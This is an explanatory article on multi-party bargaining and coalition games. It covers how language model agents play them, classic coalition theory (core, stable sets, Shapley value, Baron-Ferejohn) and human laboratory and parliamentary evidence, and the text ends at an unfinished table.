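# How language model agents behave in multi-party bargaining and coalition games

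## How a third party changes bargaining

Multi-party bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties over an outcome that affects them all. A coalition game is a simplified model in which some of the parties can join forces and impose a result on the rest. Political parties bargain this way to form a government when none of them has a majority in parliament, and so do players of the board game Diplomacy when they plan an attack. Economists and political scientists have studied coalition games since the 1940s, first with mathematics and later with human subjects. Since 2022, researchers have also tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in these games. Companies have begun to use such models to buy and negotiate on people's behalf.

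### Dividing 100 dollars

In the ultimatum game, Ana proposes how to divide 100 dollars between herself and Ben, who can only accept or refuse. If he refuses, both get nothing. A party's fallback is what it receives if there is no agreement, which here is zero for both. If Ben cared only about money, he would accept a single dollar, but people often refuse offers below roughly 30 per cent of the sum, as *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes. Human proposers offer about 40 per cent on average, according to cross-cultural research cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

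Now Cleo joins them. Any division that two of the three vote for takes effect, and they may talk for as long as they like before voting. If no division ever gets two votes, nobody receives anything. The talk might go like this:

| Offer on the table | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the offer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana suggests a nearly equal split | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| Ben makes an offer to Ana | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
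| Cleo makes an offer to Ana | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ana and Cleo |
| Ben makes an offer to Cleo | 0 | 45 | 55 | Ben and Cleo |
| Ana makes an offer to Ben | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |

If Ana, Ben and Cleo split the money equally, Ana and Ben can both gain by cutting Cleo out. Cleo then has nothing to lose, so she can offer Ana more than Ben does. That leaves Ben with nothing, and he wins Cleo's vote by offering her more than Ana does. When Ana then offers Ben 50 dollars, the three return to the division they had three offers earlier. The offers could continue forever, because coalition theorists have proved that for every division of the money, some pair can find another that is better for both of them.

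When two people bargain, a refusal hurts both sides, which gives even a poor responder some power. Under majority rule, if Cleo refuses, the other two will divide the money without her. Her protection is the chance that Ana or Ben will need a partner. Competition for partners also sets the price of a vote. Ben's fallback is zero throughout, but he would be foolish to take 33 dollars while Ana is ready to pay him 50.

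When Ana and Ben agree on 50 dollars each, they form a coalition, a group of players who act together to secure an outcome that none of them could secure alone. Suppose they shake hands on it before the vote. Only votes determine the outcome, so the handshake is a non-binding agreement, a promise that the rules of the game do not enforce. If Cleo then offers Ana 60 dollars and Ana takes it, Ana commits a betrayal, because she breaks a promise to an ally for her own gain. If she had promised Ben nothing, taking the better offer would not be a betrayal. An experimenter who wants to count betrayals therefore has to decide first what counts as a promise.

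Kingmaking, in which a player who can no longer win decides which of the others does, requires a longer game. Suppose the three divide 100 dollars ten times, and whoever has the most at the end wins a prize. After nine rounds Ana has 400 dollars, Ben has 390 and Cleo has 110. Cleo cannot catch up. Ana and Ben have little reason to vote with each other, since only one of them can take the prize, so Cleo can decide the winner by splitting the last 100 dollars evenly with either one. Some games build kingmaking into their rules. In *Agent Island* (2026), seven AI players talk in private and vote one another out, and the eliminated players then choose the winner.

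Experimenters usually stop the endless circling by limiting the number of offers and who may make them. Often one player, the proposer, chooses which division goes to the vote. Requiring all three votes instead of two restores every player's veto, including Cleo's.

### How a language model becomes a player

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages in making a language model, the model learns to predict how text continues using a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. Many people in these texts bargain, gang up on others and break promises, and the model learns to write such characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too.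 David writes her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances.

The next stage, alignment training, turns this predictor into an assistant, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless in conversation with a user. The developer gives the model dialogues between a user and an assistant. People or other models judge the replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe this as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can write, though they are unsure how complete that picture is. If they are right, the model can still write a David after alignment training, and the text that sets up a game may lead it to do so.

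These dialogues mostly contain one user. The standard chat format has one slot each for general instructions, the user and the assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when several people take part, software usually writes their names and messages into the one user slot. The paper adds that training on human preferences typically reduces those preferences to a single number. That number does not separately record the interests of someone like Cleo, who is outside the conversation and loses by it. Yang and colleagues base their argument on data formats and published training methods, and the companies' own data may well contain some group conversations.

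*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants with one main user. It describes assistants whose memory, permissions and speaker identification often center on that person, even after others have joined in. Because the review deliberately selected studies of such assistants, it cannot show how common that design is.

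A researcher who wants an assistant to bargain needs a prompt and a harness. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. The harness is the software and prompts that show the model the state of the game and collect its moves. Many of Affonso's experiments use a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Affonso prints, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt contains these rules, the choices so far and a request for the next choice. It uses neutral letters such as J and F in place of "cooperate" and "defect" so that the words do not sway the model. The harness records the answer, adds it to the history and prompts the model again. A language model is an agent when it runs in a loop like this and can observe a situation,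 send messages and take actions.

Games with three parties need a more elaborate setup than games with two. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, with a separate request to the model for each decision. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the plan to put to the vote, and then all three voted. Each representative had instructions to get the best payoff for its own group.

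Ana wants the money before anyone explains the rules to her, but an assistant has no use for points and pursues them in games like Ali's because the prompt tells it to. Changing the prompt can change how the model plays. In *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the role of a "selfish and greedy assistant", and its scores fell in nearly all of eight games. The role of a cooperative assistant raised its scores in three of them. When a model told to maximise its own payoff excludes a third party, it is following instructions, so the result is weak evidence that the model itself is greedy.

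Instructions do not fully determine how models behave, though. The prompt printed in Affonso's paper lists the points but gives no goal, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. Affonso attributes the spread mainly to how each company trains its models. Some of it may come from the opponents, since Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. But a difference in opponents cannot explain why GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even with an opponent that had just cooperated.

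### What two-player tests leave open

Most of this research has used two players. Huang and colleagues compared 16 earlier studies of language models in games, and 11 of them had no setting with more than two players. Half of the 16 looked at the prisoner's dilemma or at the ultimatum game and its variants. The five studies with larger groups mostly used auctions, guessing games and contributions to a common pot, where each player acts separately. One of the five is GTBench, whose ten games range from Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect-4 to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

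Later work is larger without being much broader in this respect. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and collected more than 800,000 decisions, but the list contains no coalition game and no majority vote. Teo gathered fifteen studies that set language models beside human subjects, and the bargaining studies among them are nearly all about ultimatum, dictator and trust games. (In a dictator game the second person cannot even refuse.)

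Many games with more than two players leave out how alliances form. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points out that social deduction games, in which players try to unmask hidden opponents, put everyone on a team from the start, so alliances can't form naturally. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), who study automated negotiation, write in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that they know of no dominant set of tests for coalition bargaining, and that experiments often rely on small artificial examples.

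Results from two-player games may not carry over to games with three. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma helps the only other player, but under majority rule, Ana's cooperation with Ben may leave Cleo worse off, and a high cooperation score doesn't predict whom the model would side with. Results carry over poorly even between two-player games. Affonso found that models that cooperate a lot in the prisoner's dilemma do not demand less when they bargain. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models on coordination with copies of themselves. Two consistently beat the standard game-theoretic benchmark in two-player games, but performance dropped substantially in team games with four or more agents. The agents could not talk or make deals, so the result bears on coalitions only indirectly.

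How an assistant behaves when a third party joins the bargaining is an open question. It might agree too readily, because its training rewarded agreeable replies. It might follow the incentives in its prompt and drop an ally as soon as somebody else offers more. Or it might misjudge what the others will accept and miss deals it could have made.

Two-player games are bad at distinguishing excessive agreeableness from self-interest. According to Teo's summary of the bargaining studies, language models make more equal offers than people and refuse fewer unfair ones. Accepting a poor offer looks overly agreeable, but a player who cares only about money should also accept it when the alternative is nothing. A third party separates the two explanations by giving the player someone else to bargain with. If Ana offers Cleo 10 dollars, an overly agreeable Cleo accepts, while a Cleo who follows her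 incentives asks Ben for more.

The final round of a repeated game shows more clearly whether a model cooperates only when it has an incentive to, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a player who follows incentives would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round. These rates are rough, because each model played only one trial against each opponent in each game. The games also had only two players, so they don't test the effect of a third.

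An early voting game shows how these explanations can combine. Huang and colleagues had ten copies of GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) play pirates who must divide 100 gold coins. The most senior pirate proposes a division. If fewer than half approve, the proposer goes overboard and the next in rank proposes. In theory, the first pirate can keep 96 coins and buy four votes with one coin each. In the game printed in the paper, the first pirate claimed all 100 coins and got no vote but its own. The second claimed 99 and also failed, although two pirates who would have received nothing voted for the plan. The third kept 50, gave 44 to the most junior pirate and one to each of the others, and everyone agreed, including three who should have held out for more. The first two proposers badly misjudged the vote and some voters accepted too little, but most of the refusals were sound.

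Newer models can make the proposer's mistake too. In one of Ali's games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a plan needed all three votes, and failure would leave the proposer with 41 points and the other two parties with 42 each. The second party had asked for a plan that gave the three parties 51, 58 and 60 points, but the proposer offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second party would have been nine points worse off than with no deal, and it voted no, so everyone received the fallback. Another available plan would have given the proposer 57 points and left both other parties better off than with no deal. The proposer had been instructed to maximise its points, yet it either expected a yes vote without any reason to or did not take the vote into account at all.

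## Coalition theory from 1944 to 1989

The circle of offers between Ana, Ben and Cleo is a problem as old as game theory. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, dates the field to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They could calculate a definite amount that each player can secure by playing well when there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, but they found no such amount for three players. What Ana can get depends on who joins her, and what her partner will accept depends on whom the partner could join instead.

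### What a group can secure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore set individual moves aside and asked what each group could secure if its members acted together. Theorists call this amount the coalition's worth and write it v(S) for a coalition S. If the pot is 1 instead of 100 dollars, any two players, or all three, can take it all under majority rule, so each of these coalitions has a worth of 1, while a player alone has a worth of 0. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied games of this kind in *Simple Games* (1954). In these games, every coalition either has no power or wins, meaning that it has enough votes or strength to impose an outcome on everyone.

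A list of worths omits who speaks first, who may make offers and how long the talks last. Serrano considers this an advantage, because a prediction that depends on such details can change when they do. But this approach, called cooperative game theory, assumes that a coalition can form and deliver what it promises its members. It can describe Ana weighing Cleo's offer against Ben's, but not Ana making a deal with Ben and then breaking it. Non-cooperative game theory, the other branch, specifies every move and allows only agreements that the players will want to keep when the time comes.

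### The empty core

The core is the set of divisions in which no group of players could make all its members better off by breaking away. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s. In the three-person majority game, the core is empty.

Suppose that shares of a for Ana, b for Ben and c for Cleo are in the core. Ana and Ben can secure 1 without Cleo, so they will break away unless a + b is at least 1. For the same reason a + c must be at least 1, and so must b + c. Adding up the three conditions counts every share twice:

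2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so a + b + c ≥ 1.5.

The pot holds only 1, so no division satisfies all three pairs.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 turned this argument into a general test. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each split their time equally between their two possible pairs, the three pairs would each work half the time and earn 1.5 in total. Bondareva and Shapley proved that when players can pay one another in money, the core contains at least one division exactly when the full group can earn at least as much as every time-sharing scheme of this sort. Here the full group earns only 1, so the core is empty.

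Vetoes change the result. If all three votes are necessary, no pair can secure anything, and every division of the pot is in the core, including one that gives Ana 99 dollars and the others 50 cents each. If a winning coalition needs Ana and one other player, Ana's share plus either other player's share must be at least the whole pot, which is possible only if Ana takes everything. A division in the core can therefore be very unequal, even though no group can do better by breaking away.

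Players can still reach agreements when the core is empty. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability because, for any agreement, some coalition has the power and the motive to overturn it.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined stability differently. In their theory, one division dominates another if some group has the power to impose it and every member of that group prefers it. Domination can be circular, as it was in Ana, Ben and Cleo's talks, so there may be no best division. They instead proposed a set of divisions, now called a stable set, in which no division dominates another and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

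The three even splits between two players, 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, form such a set. A move from one of these splits to another benefits only the player who had nothing, and that player cannot win a vote alone. In any other division of the 100 dollars, at least two players have less than 50, because two players can both have 50 or more only if they split the money evenly. Those two both prefer an even split between themselves, and they have the votes to impose it.

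Cleo can still tempt Ana away from an even split with Ben by offering 60/0/40. But Ben and Cleo both prefer 0/50/50 to that, so Ana's gain may not last. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared a stable set to an accepted standard of behaviour, in this case that partners share equally. As long as people accept the standard, they can use it to overrule any departure.

They also found that the same game can support very different standards. Suppose that by custom Cleo always gets 10 dollars, while Ana and Ben may divide the other 90 in any way. Among these divisions, whatever Ana gains Ben loses, and Cleo has no reason to take sides. If somebody proposes to give Cleo more than 10, Ana and Ben can both gain by going back to the custom. If somebody proposes to give her less, she and at least one of the others can. The same argument works for any fixed amount below 50 dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern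 called such arrangements discriminatory.

This flexibility makes stable sets weak predictions. Every division of the 100 dollars gives at least one player less than 50, so every division belongs to some discriminatory stable set. If the players settle on 70/20/10, for example, they haven't violated the theory. In 1967 William Lucas also found a game with no stable set, which ended the hope that every game would have one.

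### Parties with 48, 48 and 4 seats

In his 1953 dissertation Shapley asked how much each player contributes to the group. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution to the group's worth, taken over every order in which the players could join. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For player i in a game with n players, the formula is

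φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks player i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

Shapley derived the formula from a few requirements, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists. The players who add worth to some coalition share the full worth, so a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Renaming the players doesn't change their values. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

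In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, party A has 48, party B has 48 and party C has 4, and a government needs 51. The parties can join a coalition in six orders. The first party to join is always too small to govern, and the second always completes a majority, since even 48 and 4 make 52. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of one third, and C has as much power with 4 seats as A has with 48. If a government needs 53 seats instead, C can no longer complete a majority with either large party, and its value drops to zero.

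In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used this method in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* to measure voting power in the United States Congress and other bodies. The value need not match the outcome of any single negotiation. If each pair of three parties is equally likely to govern and splits the benefits equally, each party gets half the benefits two thirds of the time. Its average share is one third, although no government divides them three ways.

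The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that politicians who compete for a fixed prize will build coalitions just large enough to win, because every unnecessary partner takes a share. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, distinguish two precise versions of this idea. In a minimal winning coalition, the departure of any member destroys the majority. Any two of the three parties form such a coalition, but all three together do not. A least winning coalition has the fewest seats of any winning coalition. This excludes the coalition of A and B, which has 96 seats, so C governs with one of the large parties.

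The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that partners divide the benefits in proportion to what each brings to the coalition. If A governs with C, it supplies 48 of their 52 seats and should get 92 per cent, leaving C with 8. If A governs with B, each should get half. A and B should therefore both prefer C as a partner. The table compares the predictions, with shares in per cent.

| Prediction | Who governs | Shares if A governs with C |
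|---|---|---|
| Stable set of even splits | Any two parties | A 50, C 50 |
| Shapley value | Not specified | Not specified; each party averages 33 over many governments |
| Riker, counting seats | C with A or B | Not specified |
| Gamson's rule | C with A or B | A 92, C 8 |

Under the stable set, C gets half because it could leave A for B at any time. Gamson's rule gives C much less because it does not account for that threat.

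Real governments are closer to Gamson's prediction. Kamm and Siegenthaler cite a 2006 analysis by Paul Warwick and James Druckman of coalition governments in 14 West European countries, which estimated how a party's share of ministries depends on its seats and on its voting power, meaning its power to form alternative majorities. The weight on seats was between 0.63 and 0.71, and on voting power between 0.14 and 0.26. The field data are open to dispute. *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) reports that Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues analysed similar data and found an advantage for the party that makes the proposal, which Gamson's rule does not include.

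C may settle for 8 per cent, even though B might offer it more, if it commits to a coalition before bargaining over its share. Kamm and Siegenthaler suggest that parties often commit to a coalition before they divide the benefits. In Italy between 1948 and 1992, for example, parties first agreed on a coalition to designate a prime minister, who then bargained with them over the cabinet. Once C has committed, it can no longer threaten to join B, and an equal share for every seat becomes a natural place to settle. C may commit early because it otherwise risks getting nothing. On this account, the order in which parties make their commitments determines which of the two predictions applies.

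### Objections and complaints

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced the bargaining set in the early 1960s. They assumed that a coalition has already formed and asked which divisions its members could defend against one another's objections. Suppose Ana has 60 dollars and Ben has 40. Ben can object that he could take 45 and give Cleo 55. To answer him, Ana would have to keep her 60 and match Cleo's 55, which is more than the pot holds, so she has no answer. At 50/50, every objection has an answer. If Ben wants more than 50, he must offer Cleo less than 50, and Ana can offer Cleo 50 while keeping 50. For a pair in this game, the bargaining set therefore contains only the even split.

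David Schmeidler defined the nucleolus in 1969 as the division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is its worth minus what its members receive. Suppose any two of three players can claim the whole pot. If all three share it equally, each pair receives two thirds and has a complaint of one third. Any other division leaves some pair with less than two thirds and a larger complaint, so equal thirds are the nucleolus. In *The dynamics of coalition formation*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2015) instead give the even split between two players, because they assume that a pair has formed and that the third player gets nothing.

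In the three-player majority game, the Shapley value and the nucleolus give each player a third, while the bargaining set and one of the stable sets predict an even split between two players. A laboratory group that settles on 50/50/0 therefore fits more than one theory. To tell the theories apart, experimenters need games with unequal players or more than three players.

### When players care only about company

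In some situations there is no money to divide and people care only about who is in their group, as when students choose study partners. Economists call these hedonic games, a name that goes back to a 1980 paper by Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg. An outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group, possibly alone.

A partition is Nash stable if no single player would rather move to another existing group or be alone. This definition ignores whether the members of the other group want the newcomer. A partition is core stable if no set of players would all rather leave their current groups and form a new one together.

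Suppose Ana's favorite partner is Ben, Ben's is Cleo and Cleo's is Ana. Each prefers either pair to a group of three, and likes being alone least. The group of three is Nash stable, because a player who leaves it can only work alone. It isn't core stable, because any two of them would rather be a pair. No pair is core stable either. If Ana works with Ben, Ben would rather work with Cleo, and Cleo would accept because she is alone. The game therefore has no core-stable partition, and this time a player cannot keep a partner by offering more money.

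Core stability doesn't guarantee Nash stability either. If Ana wants to work with Ben and Ben wants to work alone, keeping them apart is core stable because Ben wouldn't agree to pair up. But Ana would join Ben if she didn't need his consent, so the arrangement is not Nash stable. Researchers have since counted stable groups for language models, and such counts depend on which definition of stability they use and on whether a group can turn someone away.

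### The Baron-Ferejohn model

By the 1980s many theorists were again modeling the details of bargaining that cooperative theory omits. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the most influential such model in 1989. Squintani's *Models of Elections* gives its solution for any odd number of legislators, and the case with three is easy to solve by hand.

In each round, each of the three players has a one-third chance of being the proposer. The proposer suggests how to divide the money, and the players vote on the proposal without amending it. If a majority accepts, the players receive their shares and the game ends. Otherwise, a new round begins. A dollar in the next round is worth only d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

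The solution describes players who care only about money and follow the same strategy in every round, whatever happened before. It also treats the players alike and has them vote as if their own vote decides the result, which rules out cases where two players accept a terrible offer only because each expects the other to accept it anyway.

Each player expects to receive an amount v at the start of a round, before chance selects the proposer. If an offer fails, the prospect of another round is worth dv to each player now, so a player will accept any offer of dv or more. The proposer needs only one other vote, and keeps the most by offering dv to one player and nothing to the other, which leaves 1 − dv. Since the three players cannot expect more than 1 in total, v is at most one third, so 1 − dv is larger than dv and the proposer prefers a deal to waiting.

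Each player is now equally likely to be the proposer, the partner or the player left out. This gives

v = (1/3)(1 − dv) + (1/3)(dv) + (1/3)(0) = 1/3.

The price of a vote is therefore d/3. If the rules require unanimity, the proposer has to pay this price to both other players. Each player is then the proposer one third of the time and a paid voter two thirds of the time, and v is again one third.

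| Voting rule | Proposer | One responder | Other responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 − d/3 | d/3 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 1 − 2d/3 | d/3 | d/3 |

With 100 dollars and d = 0.9, majority rule gives 70, 30 and 0, while unanimity gives 40, 30 and 30. Each vote costs the proposer 30 dollars under either rule, but unanimity requires a second vote, so the player who would otherwise get nothing receives 30 dollars from the proposer's share. The first proposal passes in both cases, so a refusal or a delay of several rounds in a laboratory game is a departure from the model.

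In the parliament with 48, 48 and 4 seats, the model with d = 1 gives C an expected share of one third, even if each party's chance of proposing matches its share of seats and C proposes only 4 per cent of the time. If C would accept a smaller share than the others, A and B would always invite it, and its prospects would improve until it required as much as they do. In equilibrium, A and B each invite C about 96 per cent of the time when they propose. These frequent invitations make up for C's weakness as a proposer, provided that A and B notice when C would accept less.

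A small change to the rules can greatly reduce the proposer's expected share. Squintani also solves a version in which a second player, selected at random, may either put the proposal to the vote or replace it with another. With three players and d = 1, the proposer then proposes to keep 60 per cent and give a partner 40 per cent. Half the time, the selected player is the one who was offered nothing, and that player makes a rival offer to the partner. The original proposer's expected share is therefore only 40 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when amendments are impossible. If d is below about 0.73, the proposer prefers to offer shares to both of the others and avoid this risk.

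In a later model by Massimo Morelli, players take turns stating what they want for themselves instead of proposing a complete division. Fréchette and colleagues compare this model with the Baron-Ferejohn model for five players with one vote each and no penalty for delay. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, the proposer gets three fifths and two partners get one fifth each. In Morelli's model, the three players who form the majority get one third each, and moving first brings no advantage.

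The assumption that players ignore the past is just as important. Squintani's notes include a proof that with five or more players and enough patience, any division can be an equilibrium if players may react to earlier rounds. For five players, the discount factor d has to exceed 0.875. The players can sustain an agreed division by punishing anyone who proposes a different one. A majority rejects the proposal, and the next proposer gives that player nothing. So when a group shares equally round after round, its members may be fair-minded, or they may be selfish and afraid of punishment.

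### Equal partners and deciding votes

Baron and Ferejohn's solution determines how much a proposer must pay for a vote, but not whose vote the proposer buys. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had thought that a theory of a symmetrical game could only describe how allies would divide the gains, not which alliance would form. With 100 dollars and d = 0.9, Ana has to pay 30 dollars for a vote. It makes no difference to her whether she pays Ben or Cleo, but the one she doesn't choose gets nothing. Her choice could depend on a friendly message, an old grudge or the order of names on a list.

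The theory does limit how consistently selfish players can favour one partner over many games. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose each other, Cleo chooses between them at random, and delay does not shrink the prize. At the start of a round, Ana and Ben then each expect 40 dollars and Cleo expects 20. Cleo would accept 20 dollars for her vote while Ben would demand 40, so a selfish Ana would switch to Cleo. If Ana keeps paying double for Ben's vote, she either values something besides money or hasn't worked out what Cleo would accept.

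When players have unequal votes, equilibrium can require proposers to choose their partners with exact frequencies. Fréchette and colleagues analyse a game in which one player has three votes, four others have one each, and the chance of proposing is proportional to votes. In equilibrium, a small player who proposes invites the large player one quarter of the time and the other three small players the rest of the time. The proposer keeps four sevenths either way, so it has no personal reason to hit that frequency. But if small players invited the large one more often, it would require a larger share to agree, and they would start to prefer each other.

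A deciding vote is harder to predict when the voter has nothing at stake. In the 1989 model, a responder offered exactly d/3 is indifferent between yes and no, and in the solution the responder votes yes. This indifference matters little because the proposer could break it by offering a cent more. In the ten-round game described earlier, Cleo is too far behind to win the prize, but her vote decides whether Ana or Ben gets it. If she cares only about winning the prize, an extra cent is worthless to her, and voting for either rival is equally rational.

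How Ana and Ben should treat Cleo in earlier rounds, such as round three, also depends on what they expect her to do in round ten. They have a reason to give her money early on if they expect her to repay past generosity, but not if they expect her to toss a coin.

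## Human subjects in coalition experiments since 1954

Coalition theory allows Ana, Ben and Cleo to end up with an even split between two of them, equal thirds, or almost any other division if they play often enough. Experimenters paid people to play such games to find out what players do in practice. The results are also a fairer standard for judging language models than the theoretical equilibria, since a model that departs from an equilibrium may be doing what most people would.

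### Early games with few rules

The mathematicians and game theorists John Nash and John Milnor helped run the first coalition experiments in 1952 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They published the results in 1954 with Gerhard Kalisch and Evar Nering. The subjects bargained face to face, with few rules about who could speak or make an offer. According to Tremewan and Vanberg, one conclusion from experiments of this kind was that personality mattered greatly, and that talkative, aggressive people did better. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of what each coalition is worth. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes a biography of Nash, according to which the results undermined the designers' remaining confidence in the theory. Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

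In 1957 the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had 30 groups of three students play a simple board game. Each player had a weight, and a larger weight moved the player's piece faster. Two players could combine their weights and agree on how to share the prize. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any pair beats the third player, so all three have the same power, like the parties with 48, 48 and 4 seats. Yet the two weaker players joined forces more often than any other pair. They may have expected the player with a weight of 4 to demand a larger share.

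Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott studied majority voting in the laboratory in 1978. Their committees of five chose a point on a board, and each member earned more the closer the point was to a private target. When the core contained a point, meaning one that no majority would vote to replace, committees usually chose a point near it. When the core was empty, their choices still clustered, although a majority could have overturned any of them. Fiorina and Plott fixed only the payments and the voting rule because they wanted procedures to develop naturally.

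Subjects who bargain face to face can see whom they are dealing with, so looks, gender and embarrassment may affect the result. From the 1970s experimenters moved the bargaining to computers, at first with a program that limited messages to a small vocabulary and took hours to learn. Different games supported different theories, with one study favouring the bargaining set and another the core. After Baron and Ferejohn published their model in 1989, most experimenters copied its rules exactly, so that a failed prediction would have to come from the players' behaviour.

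### What proposers keep

Fréchette and colleagues ran one of the most detailed of these tests at Ohio State University. Five players with one vote each divided 60 dollars, and a proposal needed three votes to pass. Everybody wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one at random for the vote. If it failed, they started again with the full 60 dollars. Thirty newcomers played ten rounds in changing groups, and 15 experienced players later did the same. In equilibrium, the proposer keeps 36 dollars, two partners get 12 dollars each, and the first proposal always passes.

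As players gained experience, they more often formed minimal winning coalitions, which leave out anyone whose vote isn't needed. Newcomers did so in 71 per cent of their first three rounds and 86 per cent of their last three, and the experienced players did so in 94 per cent of all rounds. Other one-off games of this type give similar results, and *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) puts the range across studies at 65 to 90 per cent.

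But proposers did not learn to pay their partners less, and shares hardly changed with experience. In minimal coalitions, proposers kept about 40 per cent of the money, or 24 dollars, whereas the model predicts 60 per cent. The better-paid partner got about 30 per cent. The first proposal passed in only 50 to 62 per cent of rounds.

The proposers' generosity makes sense given how people voted. Voters approved only 12 per cent of offers between 10 and 12 dollars and 41 per cent of those between 12 and 14, but 89 per cent of those between 18 and 20. If two partners vote independently and a failed proposal is still worth 12 dollars to the proposer, offering each partner 12 dollars would earn the proposer about 16 dollars on average, while offering each 18 would earn between 21 and 22. Even a purely selfish proposer who knew how these voters behaved would therefore have made generous offers.

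It is harder to explain why voters refused 12 dollars, since they could expect no more than that from another round. In this game, the proposer's share had no significant effect on their votes, which suggests they were not punishing greed. The number of other players who got nothing didn't matter either. Voters looked at their own share and apparently had a minimum in mind that was well above the equilibrium price. Fréchette and colleagues also found no significant evidence that players left a failed proposer out of their next proposals.

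A second version followed Morelli's model, in which players state their own demands in turn and the first to move should get only a third. First movers got 34 to 35 per cent. The change of rules should have reduced the first player's share by 27 percentage points, but it reduced it by only about six. Players who demanded a large share in this version risked being left out of the deal. When inexperienced players needed a fourth demand to reach a deal, the player they left out had asked for 54 per cent on average, while those included had settled for 29.

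The largest departure from equilibrium came when one player had three votes and the other four had one each. In equilibrium, as the previous section explained, a small player who proposes invites the large one only a quarter of the time. In the laboratory, small players invited the large one in more than 70 per cent of their minimal coalitions. They gained by doing so, because they kept about half the money with the large player as their partner and only a third when they had to satisfy three small ones.

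Fréchette and colleagues suspected that people were judging offers per person. Half of 60 dollars is generous for one person, even one with three votes, whereas three small partners each want a decent share. To test this, they let the large player keep only a third of whatever the coalition paid them, as if the rest went to fellow party members. This left the equilibrium unchanged, but large players now held out for more than 70 per cent of the money when a small player invited them, up from about half. Small players invited them less often, around 40 per cent of the time. The result supports the suspicion and means that players' bargaining power depends partly on how many people they seem to be bargaining for.

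### Seats and ministries

Real parties bargain on behalf of many people, and each party's share of ministries closely follows its size. Kamm and Siegenthaler quote a 1973 study by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin, which found that ministries follow Gamson's rule "almost on a one-to-one basis". The main exception is that small parties get more than their proportional share when the coalition has few members.

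Researchers have tried to infer how parties bargain from data on real governments. Fréchette and colleagues showed how unreliable this is by running the same kind of regressions on results from two versions of a laboratory game with different bargaining rules. Both versions gave similar coefficients, which resembled those from real governments. The regressions could distinguish the two versions when simulated players followed the theory exactly, but not when people played, because people bargain in much the same way under both sets of rules.

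Kamm and Siegenthaler varied the bargaining rules in an experiment with 432 students at the University of Valencia. They divided the students into groups of five or seven, and each group into three or four parties of one to three members. Each party's representative bargained over 100 points while any other members watched, and had to share the party's points equally with them. For the first minute, representatives could make proposals but not enact them. After that, any proposal with majority support took effect. In one version of the game, representatives could also commit to a coalition during the first minute and settle the division of points later.

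They made this early commitment in a third of first-round negotiations and in every negotiation from the seventh round on. Shares in this version were typically within about two percentage points of Gamson's rule, compared with eight or nine when no early commitment was possible. The table compares the estimated influence of a party's votes, and of its ability to form other majorities, with Warwick and Druckman's estimates for West European governments.

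| Setting | Weight on votes or seats | Weight on ability to form other majorities |
|---|---|---|
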